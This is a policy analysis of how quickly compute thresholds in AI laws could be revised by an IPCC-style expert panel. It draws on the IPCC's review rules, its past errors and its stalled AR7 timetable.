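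California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, also uses 10^26 operations, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass any change. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model.

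A 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, led by Girish Sastry, also recommended a review at least once a year. A year between decisions would alone produce drift equal to the yearly gain. Provided that the evidence is recent, drift would stay below 10 if the yearly gain were threefold or sixfold, but not if it were sixteenfold. If a legislature took another year to act on a recommendation, that would square the drift, turning 6 into 36.

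| Rule or proposal | Who changes the number | How often |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | When necessary |
| US order of 2023, since revoked | Secretary of Commerce | "As needed on a regular basis" |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, on a department's advice | Yearly advice |
| Sastry and colleagues' proposal | – | Review at least yearly |
| Heim and Koessler's proposal | Regulator | Check at least every couple of months |

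SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at 100 million dollars of training cost, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That threshold would have become outdated faster than one set in operations. Better methods increase the capability a developer can get from a fixed number of operations, and falling hardware prices also let the developer buy more operations with the same money each year.

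None of these laws is a cap. The closest thing to one is a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025. As Barnett summarises it, states would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, put all but small clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that would weaken the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. If the research restrictions worked, the parties could revise the threshold less often. Otherwise, a revision could require inspecting smaller clusters as well as setting a new threshold.

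### Has anyone revised a number?

No government appears to have changed a training-compute threshold after it took effect. The EU has come closest, and its experience suggests that legal powers are only part of the problem.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. A review of the threshold was still among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

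By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier and that tens of models were about to cross it. The rules for general-purpose models were to become enforceable that August.

By then, both sides of the argument over what thresholds are for would have wanted to change the number. If the training compute of the largest models grew fourfold a year, the European Commission would have had to raise the threshold from 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^26 to keep up with them. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the Commission would have had to cut the threshold to about 10^23 to keep covering models of the same capability. These two figures are almost 3,000 times apart, and evidence about efficiency cannot settle which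 is right. The Commission defines systemic risk mainly by comparison with the most advanced models at any given time, which favours the higher figure.

Expert advice was also slow to arrive. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but the European Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026. At their second regular meeting, in November, they discussed how to evaluate models and what to do about cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention the compute threshold.

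## Which IPCC steps could be shortened?

The IPCC's rules fix only 22 of the 101 weeks planned for the 1.5°C report, from agreed outline to approval. Those 22 weeks are the combined minimum lengths of three rounds of review. The other 79 depended mostly on how soon people could meet, how much time unpaid authors could spare, and how much they had to read and answer. A panel that repeatedly reassessed one compute threshold could cut most of those 79 weeks. The reviews would then take up well over half of the remaining time.

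### What the rules require

The IPCC sets out its review rules in Appendix A to the principles governing its work. Experts should normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and at least six. Governments and experts should have at least eight weeks for the second draft, and governments should then have another eight for the revised summary. Even with only six weeks for the first draft, review takes 22 weeks, not counting the time needed for drafting and revision.

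Each minimum applies "except to the extent decided by the Panel", so governments could agree on a four-week review for one report without rewriting the procedures. But they would need consensus, so any one government could insist on the full eight weeks. Changing the procedures would probably take longer. The panel is supposed to review them every five years, but in March 2026, according to the IPCC, it postponed the review to future sessions.

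The panel has recently kept review periods close to eight weeks, even where it could make them shorter. All three review rounds for the 1.5°C report were planned to last eight weeks. *IPCC Methodology Report on Inventories for Short-lived Climate Forcers* (2026), a notice on the British government's website, gives the dates of the expert review of a first draft as 5 January to 27 February 2026, two days short of eight weeks.

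For a special report, the rules set no minimum for scoping, choosing authors, writing, answering comments or preparing for the approval session.

### What fixes the length of each step

The durations in the table, given in weeks, come from the timetable the IPCC adopted for the 1.5°C report, except for the scoping figure, which is the time between accepting the task and agreeing on the outline.

| Step | Weeks for the 1.5°C report | Minimum in the rules | What mostly fixes the length |
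|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping and outline | About 26 | None | Meeting calendar |
| Finding authors | 19 | None | Nominations and the search for balance |
| First draft | 21 | None | Volunteer labour, amount of literature |
| Expert review | 8 | 6 | Rule |
| Redrafting | 14 | None | Volunteer labour, number of comments |
| Expert and government review | 8 | 8 | Rule |
| Redrafting | 14 | None | Volunteer labour, number of comments |
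| Final government review | 8 | 8 | Rule |
| Last revisions | 8 | None | Number of comments, meeting calendar |
| Approval session | 1 | None | Meeting calendar |

Scoping is slow because each stage has to wait for a meeting. If every report addressed the same question, governments could settle the outline, schedule and budget once. For a compute threshold, the outline could cover how much training compute it now takes to reach certain capabilities, how fast that amount is falling, and how reliable the estimates are.

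The IPCC has never agreed on regular updates of that sort. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes how the panel looked in 2017 for ways to match its cycle to the five-yearly global stocktake. The panel considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway through, and targeted special reports within the existing seven-year cycle. The task group that studied these options could not recommend one.

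Finding authors takes months because the Bureau must wait for nominations and then meet the panel's criteria for balance. For the main volumes of the current cycle, the panel selected authors in August 2025, about half a year after agreeing on the outlines. Selecting authors for a shorter report would not be much quicker. A balanced team of 15 may even be harder to assemble than one of 90, since each author has to meet more of the criteria.

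Unpaid labour matters most in drafting. The plan for the 1.5°C report gave authors 49 weeks to write the first draft and redraft it twice. They spent four of those weeks together at author meetings and the other 45 working from home, around their regular jobs. If an author could spare one day a week, those 45 weeks would amount to nine weeks of full-time work. The true figure surely varied a lot between authors, but this gives a rough idea of how much drafting time is spent waiting for authors to be free.

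Reviewing the literature could also take less time. The 1.5°C report cited over 6,000 references, whereas the main published estimates of efficiency gains come from a handful of studies.

The rules set review periods because each government needs time to agree on a single set of comments. A 20-page draft is faster to read than a 600-page one, but it may wait just as long for an official to get to it. Experts are more flexible, so cutting their review from eight weeks to six is probably the easiest saving, though a small one.

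Answering comments takes much longer than collecting them. The plan for the 1.5°C report set aside 16 weeks for the first two reviews and 28 for the redrafting that followed. IPCC (2011) records a proposal for reducing this work from the InterAcademy Council, which had reviewed the panel's procedures. Review editors would summarise the most important issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and send no written reply to purely editorial ones. The panel responded to the council's advice on review editors with a guidance note, which it encouraged authors and editors to follow, and raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four.

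Last revisions depend partly on the comments and partly on when governments are due to meet.

The approval session lasts about a week, but the wait for it to start could delay a quick review by longer. The panel met in March and October 2026 and will meet again in March 2027. If meetings were six months apart and a report could be finished at any time of year, the average wait would be three months. The panel avoids this by scheduling each report to be ready for a particular session, which works when a report takes two years but would be hard to keep up for one that takes a few months.

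Governments can also meet online at fairly short notice, which avoids travel and the wait for a venue but doesn't make them agree any sooner. Bomzan reports that after the October 2026 session ended without a decision on the timetable or the budget, delegates were asked in a letter dated 26 October to keep 1–3 December free for a virtual session, about five weeks later. According to Down To Earth (2026), that session ran into the early hours of 4 December and settled only the budget for the following year.

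Better rules for the meeting don't seem to help much either. In 2011 the panel discussed setting up contact groups earlier in approval sessions. These are smaller groups of delegates who try to settle a dispute outside the main meeting. Everyone liked the idea, but the panel left the decision to the chairs instead of changing the rules. At the five-day session in October 2026, the chair set up a contact group on the timetable on the second day. The group narrowed seven options to four, but only late in the week, and time ran out before governments could choose one.

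### The shorter route that already exists

The IPCC can also publish a Technical Paper, which the Plenary does not need to approve. The climate convention's member governments or subsidiary bodies can request one, and the IPCC's Bureau can agree without waiting for the Plenary to meet. The IPCC can also commission one itself.

The Bureau selects a team of authors in the usual way. Experts and governments then review the draft at the same time, for at least four weeks. The authors revise it with the help of at least two review editors for the whole paper, compared with two to four per chapter of a full report. Governments get at least four more weeks to comment, and the authors finish the text in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board. If the paper does not properly reflect a government's objection, the Bureau can have it added in a footnote, so a single government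 can record its disagreement without stopping publication.

The two reviews take at least eight weeks instead of 22, but each paper must state prominently that the panel has not considered it for formal acceptance or approval.

The restriction on sources is a bigger problem for a compute threshold. A Technical Paper can use only the panel's existing reports, the parts of cited studies on which those reports relied, and the models and scenarios behind the reports. Suppose an AI panel with the same rule had estimated a sixfold yearly efficiency gain in its last full report. The panel could probably use a Technical Paper to work out what that implied for next year's threshold. But if new research then put the gain at sixteenfold, the paper would still have to use the old estimate, even though the new evidence was the reason to revise the threshold.

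The IPCC has also not published a Technical Paper in many years. The existing ones date from 1996 to 2008 (IPCC, 2026), and the last was about water. Without recent examples, any estimate of how quickly the IPCC could produce a new one rests on the minimum periods in the rules.

Reports of workshops and expert meetings are even quicker to produce, because they count as supporting material and need no formal review. An AI panel could bring together twenty specialists, publish their views on a threshold within weeks and leave regulators to judge them. But the panel would not endorse those views, which would remove most of the reason for having an IPCC-style body.

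### Three timetables for a threshold review

The timetables below apply these rules to a short report on one compute threshold. All three start after governments have agreed on the outline. The first repeats the 1.5°C plan unchanged. The other two rest on these assumptions:

- Governments have agreed on a fixed outline that applies to every review, and the same authors stay in place from one review to the next.
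- The report has about 20 pages, and the team has about 15 authors, who can work on it nearly full time while a review is under way.
- Authors follow new research between reviews, so they can produce a first draft in four weeks.
- Redrafting takes three weeks after each review, except the last, which needs two.
- Every review lasts the minimum time in the rules.
- Any approval session takes place as soon as the text is ready.

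| Stage (weeks) | 1.5°C sequence | Standing authors | Technical Paper format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding authors | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| First draft | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert review | 8 | 6 | – |
| Redrafting | 14 | 3 | – |
| Expert and government review | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Redrafting | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Final government review | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Last revisions | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval session | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 101 | 35 | 17 |
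| Total in months | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| Evidence lag in months | 9 | 5 | 3, or at least 9 under the IPCC's rule on sources |

The evidence lag depends on when the panel stops accepting new evidence. The table assumes that it stops when it sends outside experts the last draft they will review, so that they can check everything in the report. For the 1.5°C report, papers had to be submitted to a journal before that point but could be accepted until some time after it.

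Redrafting in three weeks would be demanding but possible if the number of comments scales with a report's length. The first two reviews of the 1.5°C report brought in about 38,400 comments on a text that ended up at 600 pages or more, or roughly 64 comments a page. At that rate, a 20-page draft would attract about 1,300. Over two three-week redrafting periods, a team of 15 would have to deal with two comments per person per day, about the same as the team behind the 1.5°C report. But comments may not scale with length, because every government and every large AI developer would have an opinion on the one number that mattered, however short the report.

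A standing panel of authors would cut the total time by about two-thirds. It would cut the evidence lag by less than half, because the time saved comes mostly from choosing authors and writing the first draft, when new evidence can still be added. If the panel started each review on the day it finished the last, its evidence would be about 13 months old just before each new decision. That would keep drift below tenfold if efficiency improved sixfold a year, but not if it improved sixteenfold.

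The Technical Paper format would do better on both counts if the panel could use new evidence, but much worse under the IPCC's rule on sources. Suppose authors started a paper on the day governments approved an eight-month review. The evidence in that review would already be 22 weeks old, and the paper would take another 17 weeks. By publication the evidence would be nine months old, the same as in the 1.5°C sequence, and each month's delay in starting the paper would add another month. An AI panel that copied the short format should therefore drop the restriction on sources, although its new findings would then get only the lighter review that the IPCC reserves for older evidence.

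### Where a saved week counts most

If each review starts as soon as the previous one ends, saving a week after the evidence cut-off reduces average drift as much as saving three weeks before it. Average drift depends on the evidence lag plus half the revision interval. A week saved after the cut-off shortens both the lag and the interval, which reduces that sum by a week and a half, while a week saved before it shortens only the interval, which reduces the sum by half a week.

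In the timetable with standing authors, the panel could merge the first two reviews into a single eight-week review by experts and governments. This would also remove a redrafting period, saving nine weeks in total and shortening the whole review to six months. Alternatively, the panel could keep all three reviews and shorten the final one from eight weeks to four. That would save fewer than half as many weeks but reduce average drift by more, because all four weeks come after the cut-off.

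### Staff, standing authors and a running file of evidence

Paying authors would speed up the writing, but the panel would need the money first. In October 2026 governments failed to agree on an IPCC budget for the rest of the current cycle, leaving it in what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis". In December they agreed on funds for only one year. Volunteers carry on when a budget is late. If the panel relied on paid staff, any government that disliked a proposed threshold could delay it by holding up the budget, unless the panel was funded for several years at a time.

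A standing author panel would help more, with fewer drawbacks. It would save the 19 weeks spent finding authors in every review after the first, and the authors would already know the evidence and one another. The UN's scientific panel on AI is similar, with 40 members who serve three-year terms. A standing panel could still bring in newcomers by replacing a third of its members every year. Its members would need regular time off from their other jobs, which is a lot to ask of unpaid academics.

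Continuous tracking of the literature makes a four-week first draft plausible. The authors or a small staff would add each new study to a running file as it appeared, note its methods, and update the estimates, rather than starting a search when a review begins. This would be manageable for efficiency gains, because even a busy month would bring only a few new studies. The file would be more useful if it also included test results that developers or government institutes had shared before publication. The IPCC's rules on unpublished material already allow for this.

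Tracking would also help the panel see when a review was urgent. Most of the time, the data in the file would match the expected rate. If a new model suddenly reached a worrying capability with a tenth of the compute, the panel could start a review early.

### AI tools

The IPCC is still working out how to use AI in its own reports. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* notes that generative AI tools were not widely available during the IPCC's first six cycles, so the panel now faces new choices about how to find the literature, assess it, and communicate the results. AI was also on the agenda of a workshop on assessment methods that the IPCC (2026) held in Reading in February. Members of the workshop's steering committee wrote its *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), which the panel has not reviewed or endorsed.

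Governments took the first formal step at the October 2026 session. They agreed on a new process for making sure that the panel uses AI appropriately, according to an IPCC statement quoted by Down To Earth, though they could not agree on a timetable or a budget. The new process doesn't in itself make any report faster.

In the timetable with standing authors, AI tools could save at most 12 of the 35 weeks, even if they did all the writing, redrafting and last revisions instantly and perfectly. The other 23 weeks consist of reviews and the approval session. Paid staff would save time in the same 12 weeks, so the two savings would overlap. AI tools could help more with ordinary special reports and full assessments. Writing and revising took up 57 of the 101 weeks in the 1.5°C plan, and a full assessment draws on tens of thousands of articles, which no author team can read in full.

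In a threshold review, a language model would be least useful for screening the literature, because there is little to screen and the work comes before the cut-off. It would be more useful for handling comments. It could group the 200 comments that make the same point, send each to the right author, and flag places where two governments want opposite changes. Authors would still have to decide what to do, and review editors would have to check that the software had not hidden an important objection among similar ones. Five of the eight weeks spent on comments come after the cut-off, so halving them would reduce drift by about as much as finishing the first draft seven or eight weeks sooner, if drafting took that long.

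However, reviewers will have the same tools. If a lobbyist can produce fifty plausible comments in a minute, the number of comments could rise faster than the panel's ability to sort them. The InterAcademy Council's advice to answer the main issues in detail and the rest briefly would then matter more than any software.

Using AI to *assess* evidence would be particularly awkward for this subject. A panel might ask a company's model to weigh studies of how dangerous that company's models are. The model could be wrong even if the company didn't intend it to be, and critics of a threshold would be quick to point out that possibility. Using several developers' models and publishing the instructions would help, but the report's authors should still judge how certain a finding is.

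### Parallel reviews

The IPCC already runs the first review of the summary alongside the second review of the full report. Merging more reviews, or letting reviews of different reports overlap, is harder because the same few officials in each government have to read everything.

How far to compress the schedule is one of the main disputes over the current cycle's timetable. Under all four options left at the end of the October 2026 session, the first volume would come out in April or May 2028. Three would spread the set over four to nine months, and the fourth over 14. Bomzan reports that Saudi Arabia doubted the compressed schedules were feasible, citing overlapping reviews, approval sessions close together and governments' limited capacity. Russia also wanted no overlaps. But Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia thought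 the panel could meet the 2028 deadline and still protect developing countries' participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving those countries more support.

A threshold panel could avoid most of this because it would produce one short report instead of three long ones. It could even start the next review before finishing the last. With standing authors and the review periods in the table, it could start a new review every 19 weeks without asking governments to read two drafts at once. It would then reach a decision about every four and a half months instead of every eight, and its evidence would be at most nine and a half months old by the time of the next decision. However, governments would have a draft to review for 16 weeks out of every 19. A large ministry could assign someone to this permanently, but a small one could not and would probably stop commenting.

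### Written approval

Replacing the approval session with a written procedure would save time mainly by avoiding the wait for a meeting. The session itself takes a week, so giving governments four weeks to approve the final text in writing would lengthen the review by three weeks, unless the panel also dropped the final round of comments. If the alternative is waiting for the next half-yearly Plenary, a four-week written procedure would save about two months on average, all of it after the cut-off.

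The panel would also need a rule for handling objections. Delegates meeting in person can revise the wording until nobody objects, but a written procedure without such a rule might need many rounds of letters. The European Union's procedure for changing its threshold treats silence as consent. Technical Papers avoid the problem because the authors and the Bureau decide the final text, and disagreements go in a footnote.

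A panel with standing authors could combine these changes by merging the first two reviews, halving the final one and letting the Bureau finish the text. The review would then take 21 weeks, or just under five months, and the evidence would be about four months old at the end. Governments would still see the draft twice and could comment on every line, but no government could block it.

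## What would faster review and approval cost?

A faster panel might let more errors through, exclude people with less time or money, and lose the support of governments that had too little say. The IPCC's record suggests that extra weeks of review alone don't catch many errors. The risks to participation and government support are more serious, but slow procedures carry them too. Some IPCC sessions have continued after small delegations had to fly home, and for almost three years a minority of governments has kept the panel from setting dates for its main reports.

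### How a false date survived review

The IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". In a letter to *Science* titled *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) calculated that the ice would have had to melt 25 times faster than it had in previous decades. They traced the date to a 2005 WWF report cited in the volume, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about an Indian glaciologist's forecast. The volume also stated that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas seem to come from a 1996 study of all glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the date as 2350.

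One expert reviewer pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear by 2035 and still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. Japan's government asked how certain the authors were, but the date stayed in. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who helped write the volume on physical science, later said he had warned about the figure in 2006.

The claim did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments never reviewed it line by line. It became a scandal in January 2010, 33 months after governments had accepted the volume. The IPCC then admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

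More time alone would probably not have helped the authors catch the error. They had worked on the volume for years, and reviewers had commented on two drafts. Someone needed to look up where WWF had found the date, which might have taken an afternoon. But drafts of the 2007 assessment drew about 90,000 comments, and authors rushing through thousands of them may not spend an afternoon on any one. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments on this passage.

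Besides better handling of comments, the council wanted authors to flag claims based on sources that weren't peer reviewed. It also criticised them for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence. None of this requires a longer review period. In 2011 the panel also adopted a procedure for correcting mistakes in finished reports without waiting for the next assessment.

Government review doesn't reliably catch errors either, even when a government knows the subject well. The same 2007 volume listed 55% of the Netherlands as below sea level, when the correct figure was 26%. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong figure.

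A panel could therefore shorten the time for collecting comments without much risk of missing more errors, but shortening the time for answering them is riskier unless the number of comments also falls. Having specialists who did not write the text check the most important figures would also help. Kaser and his colleagues on the physical science volume could easily have corrected the glacier date, but they were busy with a different report.

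### What governments change in a summary

Governments shape a summary well before they meet to approve it. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts from the fifth assessment cycle. It found that authors revised the text heavily before the approval sessions, and that the sessions mostly made the summaries longer, as delegates asked for clarification and detail. If that pattern holds, a panel that dropped the approval session but kept the written comments would preserve a good deal of governments' influence.

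De Pryck (2021) followed one of those summaries, from the 2014 synthesis report, in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*. In her account, authors and delegates construct a consensus as they write, rather than simply recording one that already exists among scientists. They add qualifications, reword sentences and leave out what they can't settle. When governments met in Copenhagen to approve that summary, they dropped a planned box on "dangerous" interference with the climate, although preventing it is the stated aim of the UN climate convention.

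The losses were larger in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had removed almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence or an example removed. Delegates also cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared the figures would influence who had to make cuts. The deleted material remained in the longer report, but few officials read it.

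Governments have kept fighting over wording since then, and the 2023 session that finished the sixth cycle ended two days late. During that session, according to Quartz, China tried to remove a central finding about how far emissions had to fall, though it was willing to leave the same numbers in a chart. Norway weakened some language on cutting emissions, and Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change.

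In return, all governments recognise the findings of an approved summary as a factual basis, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) explains. Courts also rely on the panel's reports. The International Court of Justice used them as the main basis for its July 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

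Nobody can say how much of that authority comes from line-by-line approval, because the panel has never issued the same report with and without it. The 1.5°C report went through full approval, and some governments still refused to welcome it two months later. Even so, dropping the approval session seems unwise for a climate report. It would save only about a week after years of work, and the text that governments cut from the summary is usually still in the chapters. A panel that reported every few months would gain more from dropping the session.

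### Almost three years without a timetable

The panel must also set its calendar by consensus, and the delay there has been far longer. Since January 2024, governments have been trying to agree on dates for the seventh cycle's three main volumes. The table draws on the IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) for the first five sessions and on Carbon Brief and Down To Earth for the last two.

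| Session | What governments agreed | What happened to the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Which reports to produce, with a synthesis by late 2029 | Governments asked the Bureau to propose months |
| Sofia, July–August 2024 | The outline of the cities report | No agreement |
| Hangzhou, February–March 2025 | Outlines of the three volumes and work for 2025 | Two proposals, no agreement |
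| Lima, October 2025 | Work for 2026 | Compromise proposal failed |
| Bangkok, March 2026 | To discuss how to make progress | No agreement |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | A process for using AI | Four options, no agreement |
| Online, December 2026 | A budget for 2027 | Put off until March 2027 |

The proposals themselves are not far apart. Bomzan gives the approval dates in each of them.

| Proposal | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
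|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | February 2028 | March 2028 | April 2028 |
| Co-chairs, 2024 | May 2028 | June 2028 | July–August 2028 |
| Co-chairs' compromise, 2025 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| New option, October 2026 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| New option, October 2026 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Based on Saudi and Indian submissions | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

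The co-chairs' compromise and the slowest option set the same date for the physical science volume. Their dates differ by nine months for the volume on impacts and ten months for the one on cutting emissions. Governments have argued over these differences for nearly three years.

That difference matters because the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. All three volumes would appear before then under the compromise, but only one would under the slowest option.

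### The case for more time

Kenya, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and South Africa are among the countries that have asked for a slower schedule. Their strongest argument is that a faster one would strain the people who review drafts for governments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) records Kenya's complaint that back-to-back reviews put a heavy burden on its officials, and that the volume on impacts has the most chapters but too little time. China said it had trouble coordinating comments across its government. Kenya called a realistic schedule "a great equalizer", and South Africa said that countries with few specialists would struggle with an overloaded timetable.

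Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya in the IPCC's work, said in an article quoted by Carbon Brief that developing countries did not have enough time to do research, publish it and contribute properly. A later cut-off date would let authors use more research from those countries.

These countries also object to timing reports to fit the stocktake. India pointed out in Lima that no IPCC rule requires a report to meet a stocktake deadline. Saudi Arabia argued that the panel has a broader purpose than supplying one UN process, and Russia warned that aligning reports with the stocktake would send a bad signal. In earlier years, the panel studied how to match its cycles to the stocktake but never agreed on a way, which these countries can cite as precedent.

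India weakened the argument about research, however, by suggesting in Lima that the panel keep the existing cut-off date for literature and make the rest of the schedule more flexible. The extra months would help governments review the drafts, but they would not bring in new research from poorer countries, and the evidence would be older by the time governments approved the report.

### The case for delivery in 2028

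Supporters of the faster timetable include the European Union, many Latin American countries, the small island states and the least developed countries. Many of them depend on the IPCC because they can't assess the science themselves. Australia made this point in Lima, and Vanuatu said that delay would deprive countries of information before important meetings. Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist and vice-chair of the working group on impacts, also supports the faster timetable, from outside government. He told Hindustan Times that poorer countries could use the volume on impacts and adaptation in negotiations if they had it before the stocktake ends.

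Supporters of the schedule deny that it is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis noted in Sofia that it was shorter than the sixth cycle's but included fewer special reports. Antigua and Barbuda put the cycle's length at about six and a half years, in line with recent practice.

They also argue that a *longer* schedule would exclude people. Joy Pereira, a co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, thought authors might lose interest if the work dragged on. Sweden pointed out that authors would have more literature to read, and São Tomé and Príncipe expected a longer cycle to strain its government. India replied that this did not match its experience. Russia thought the risk of losing authors was minimal.

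Even on the faster timetable, the reports would be late for the stocktake. Governments were due to start collecting information in November 2026, and their technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Under the compromise, the physical science volume would arrive in the last weeks of that assessment and the other two after it, in time only for the political phase. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate secretariat official, told Carbon Brief that it was "already kind of late" for governments to consider the reports properly. Without them, governments could use other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the gap between climate targets and action. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that science is only one of the inputs to a political process.

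On the evidence so far, the countries asking for more time have a reasonable point about government reviewers, but they don't represent all developing countries. Nepal, the Gambia, Haiti and many island states also have small governments but want the reports sooner.

### The compromise that failed

In Lima the co-chairs proposed changes to address the complaints about review. They lengthened some review periods, left more time between the last drafts and the approval sessions, and put two months between approval sessions. They also let the reviews of two volumes overlap so that experts could read both drafts together.

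Belize preferred the original plan but accepted the new one. Grenada called it "a compromise of a compromise". Saudi Arabia and India said the new plan still had overlapping and back-to-back reviews, and asked for completion in 2029. Kenya, with Saudi support, then asked for a chart of the whole schedule. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, presented one that evening, and delegates objected to further overlaps it showed, including clashes with UN climate meetings and national holidays. Skea, who had once co-chaired a working group, said he struggled to see why slightly overlapping reviews were a problem. He suggested using ranges of dates instead of fixed months, but a contact group could not agree on that either.

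Delegates resorted to approving one year's work at a time, which Skea had said everyone considered the worst option. They had also stopped trusting one another on small matters. Germany, France and others wanted the minutes of earlier sessions to name the countries behind each position, but Saudi Arabia refused. By the end of the Bangkok session, governments had failed to approve the minutes of three sessions in a row, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

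Governments have proposed several other safeguards. South Korea suggested training for developing countries and more use of research published outside academic journals. Switzerland proposed a task force on inclusion, and Italy suggested that governments' experts help one another. Delegates in Addis Ababa discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that the change could raise the cost of completing the cycle by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

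Paying for a second delegate would help a small country more than a few extra weeks, since two people can follow two meetings or read two drafts. But the panel can hardly pay for its current work. Skea said that contributions were 3.5 million Swiss francs a year and would have to rise above 5.8 million without spending cuts.

### Is it obstruction?

France's government has expressed concern about "attempts to arbitrarily slow down" the reports. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries opposing the faster timetable resemble the group that has held up UN talks on cutting emissions. Rhein-Zeitung reports that countries that produce a lot of oil, gas or coal tried to delay the reports because they reject calls for stricter measures.

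The pattern is suspicious, but the countries may not all have the same motive. In Bangkok, Skea had left the timetable off the agenda because he saw no sign that governments were ready to change their positions. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya were among those who insisted on discussing it, which they probably wouldn't have done if they only wanted to stall. India blamed the panel's leadership for the inflexibility. De Pryck thinks there is clearly some obstruction, alongside "interesting and legitimate comments on inclusivity and diversity".

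Under the consensus rule, an objection has the same effect whether it is sincere or tactical. In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times, eight countries preferred to receive the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions in 2029: Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. They make up about 4% of the membership. Others sympathised with them, but any one of the eight would have been enough to block consensus.

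They could also use the budget. India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing money until the panel had settled its work plan. Skea suspended the session before either was settled, so the panel went seven weeks without a budget for the following year. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter saying they would carry on regardless. Governments repeated the argument in similar terms at the climate summit in November, according to Europa Press.

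When the IPCC agreed on its 2027 budget in December, it postponed both the timetable and funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main volumes, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called this announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

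Governments did not decide between the proposals before the end of 2026, so the countries that wanted more time may now get it without having persuaded anyone. Skea had warned in April 2026 that the panel could deliver everything by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by then. The proposals have shared the same early steps so far, but he said they would diverge during 2027.

The long meetings have hurt some of the countries that consensus is supposed to protect. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that many small delegations in Hangzhou, especially from island states and the least developed countries, could not stay for the extra 30 hours, and the others took the final decisions without them. Some delegates from island states and other developing countries also had to leave the Addis Ababa meeting early. Some countries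 with little money stayed away from the Bangkok meeting because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda. Only 89 of the panel's 195 members sent anyone to Lima.

### A short review of one number

A panel on compute thresholds would have far less evidence to check than the IPCC, but each mistake would matter more. The glacier error was in one paragraph of a long volume and changed none of the main conclusions. A threshold review might depend on a single estimate of the yearly efficiency gain. Suppose a panel had set a cap for a year ahead using Scher's early, mistaken figure of 200-fold instead of the corrected median of 16-fold. The cap would have been more than 12 times lower, and companies might have had to stop training harmless models.

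Frequent reviews would also give the panel more chances to correct a mistake. The glacier date stood for 33 months, and a panel on an eight-month schedule would have reviewed its number four times in that period. But a standing team of authors might carry its old figure forward, so someone outside the team should recalculate the main estimate from the original data each time. They could do this during the expert review, so it need not lengthen the process.

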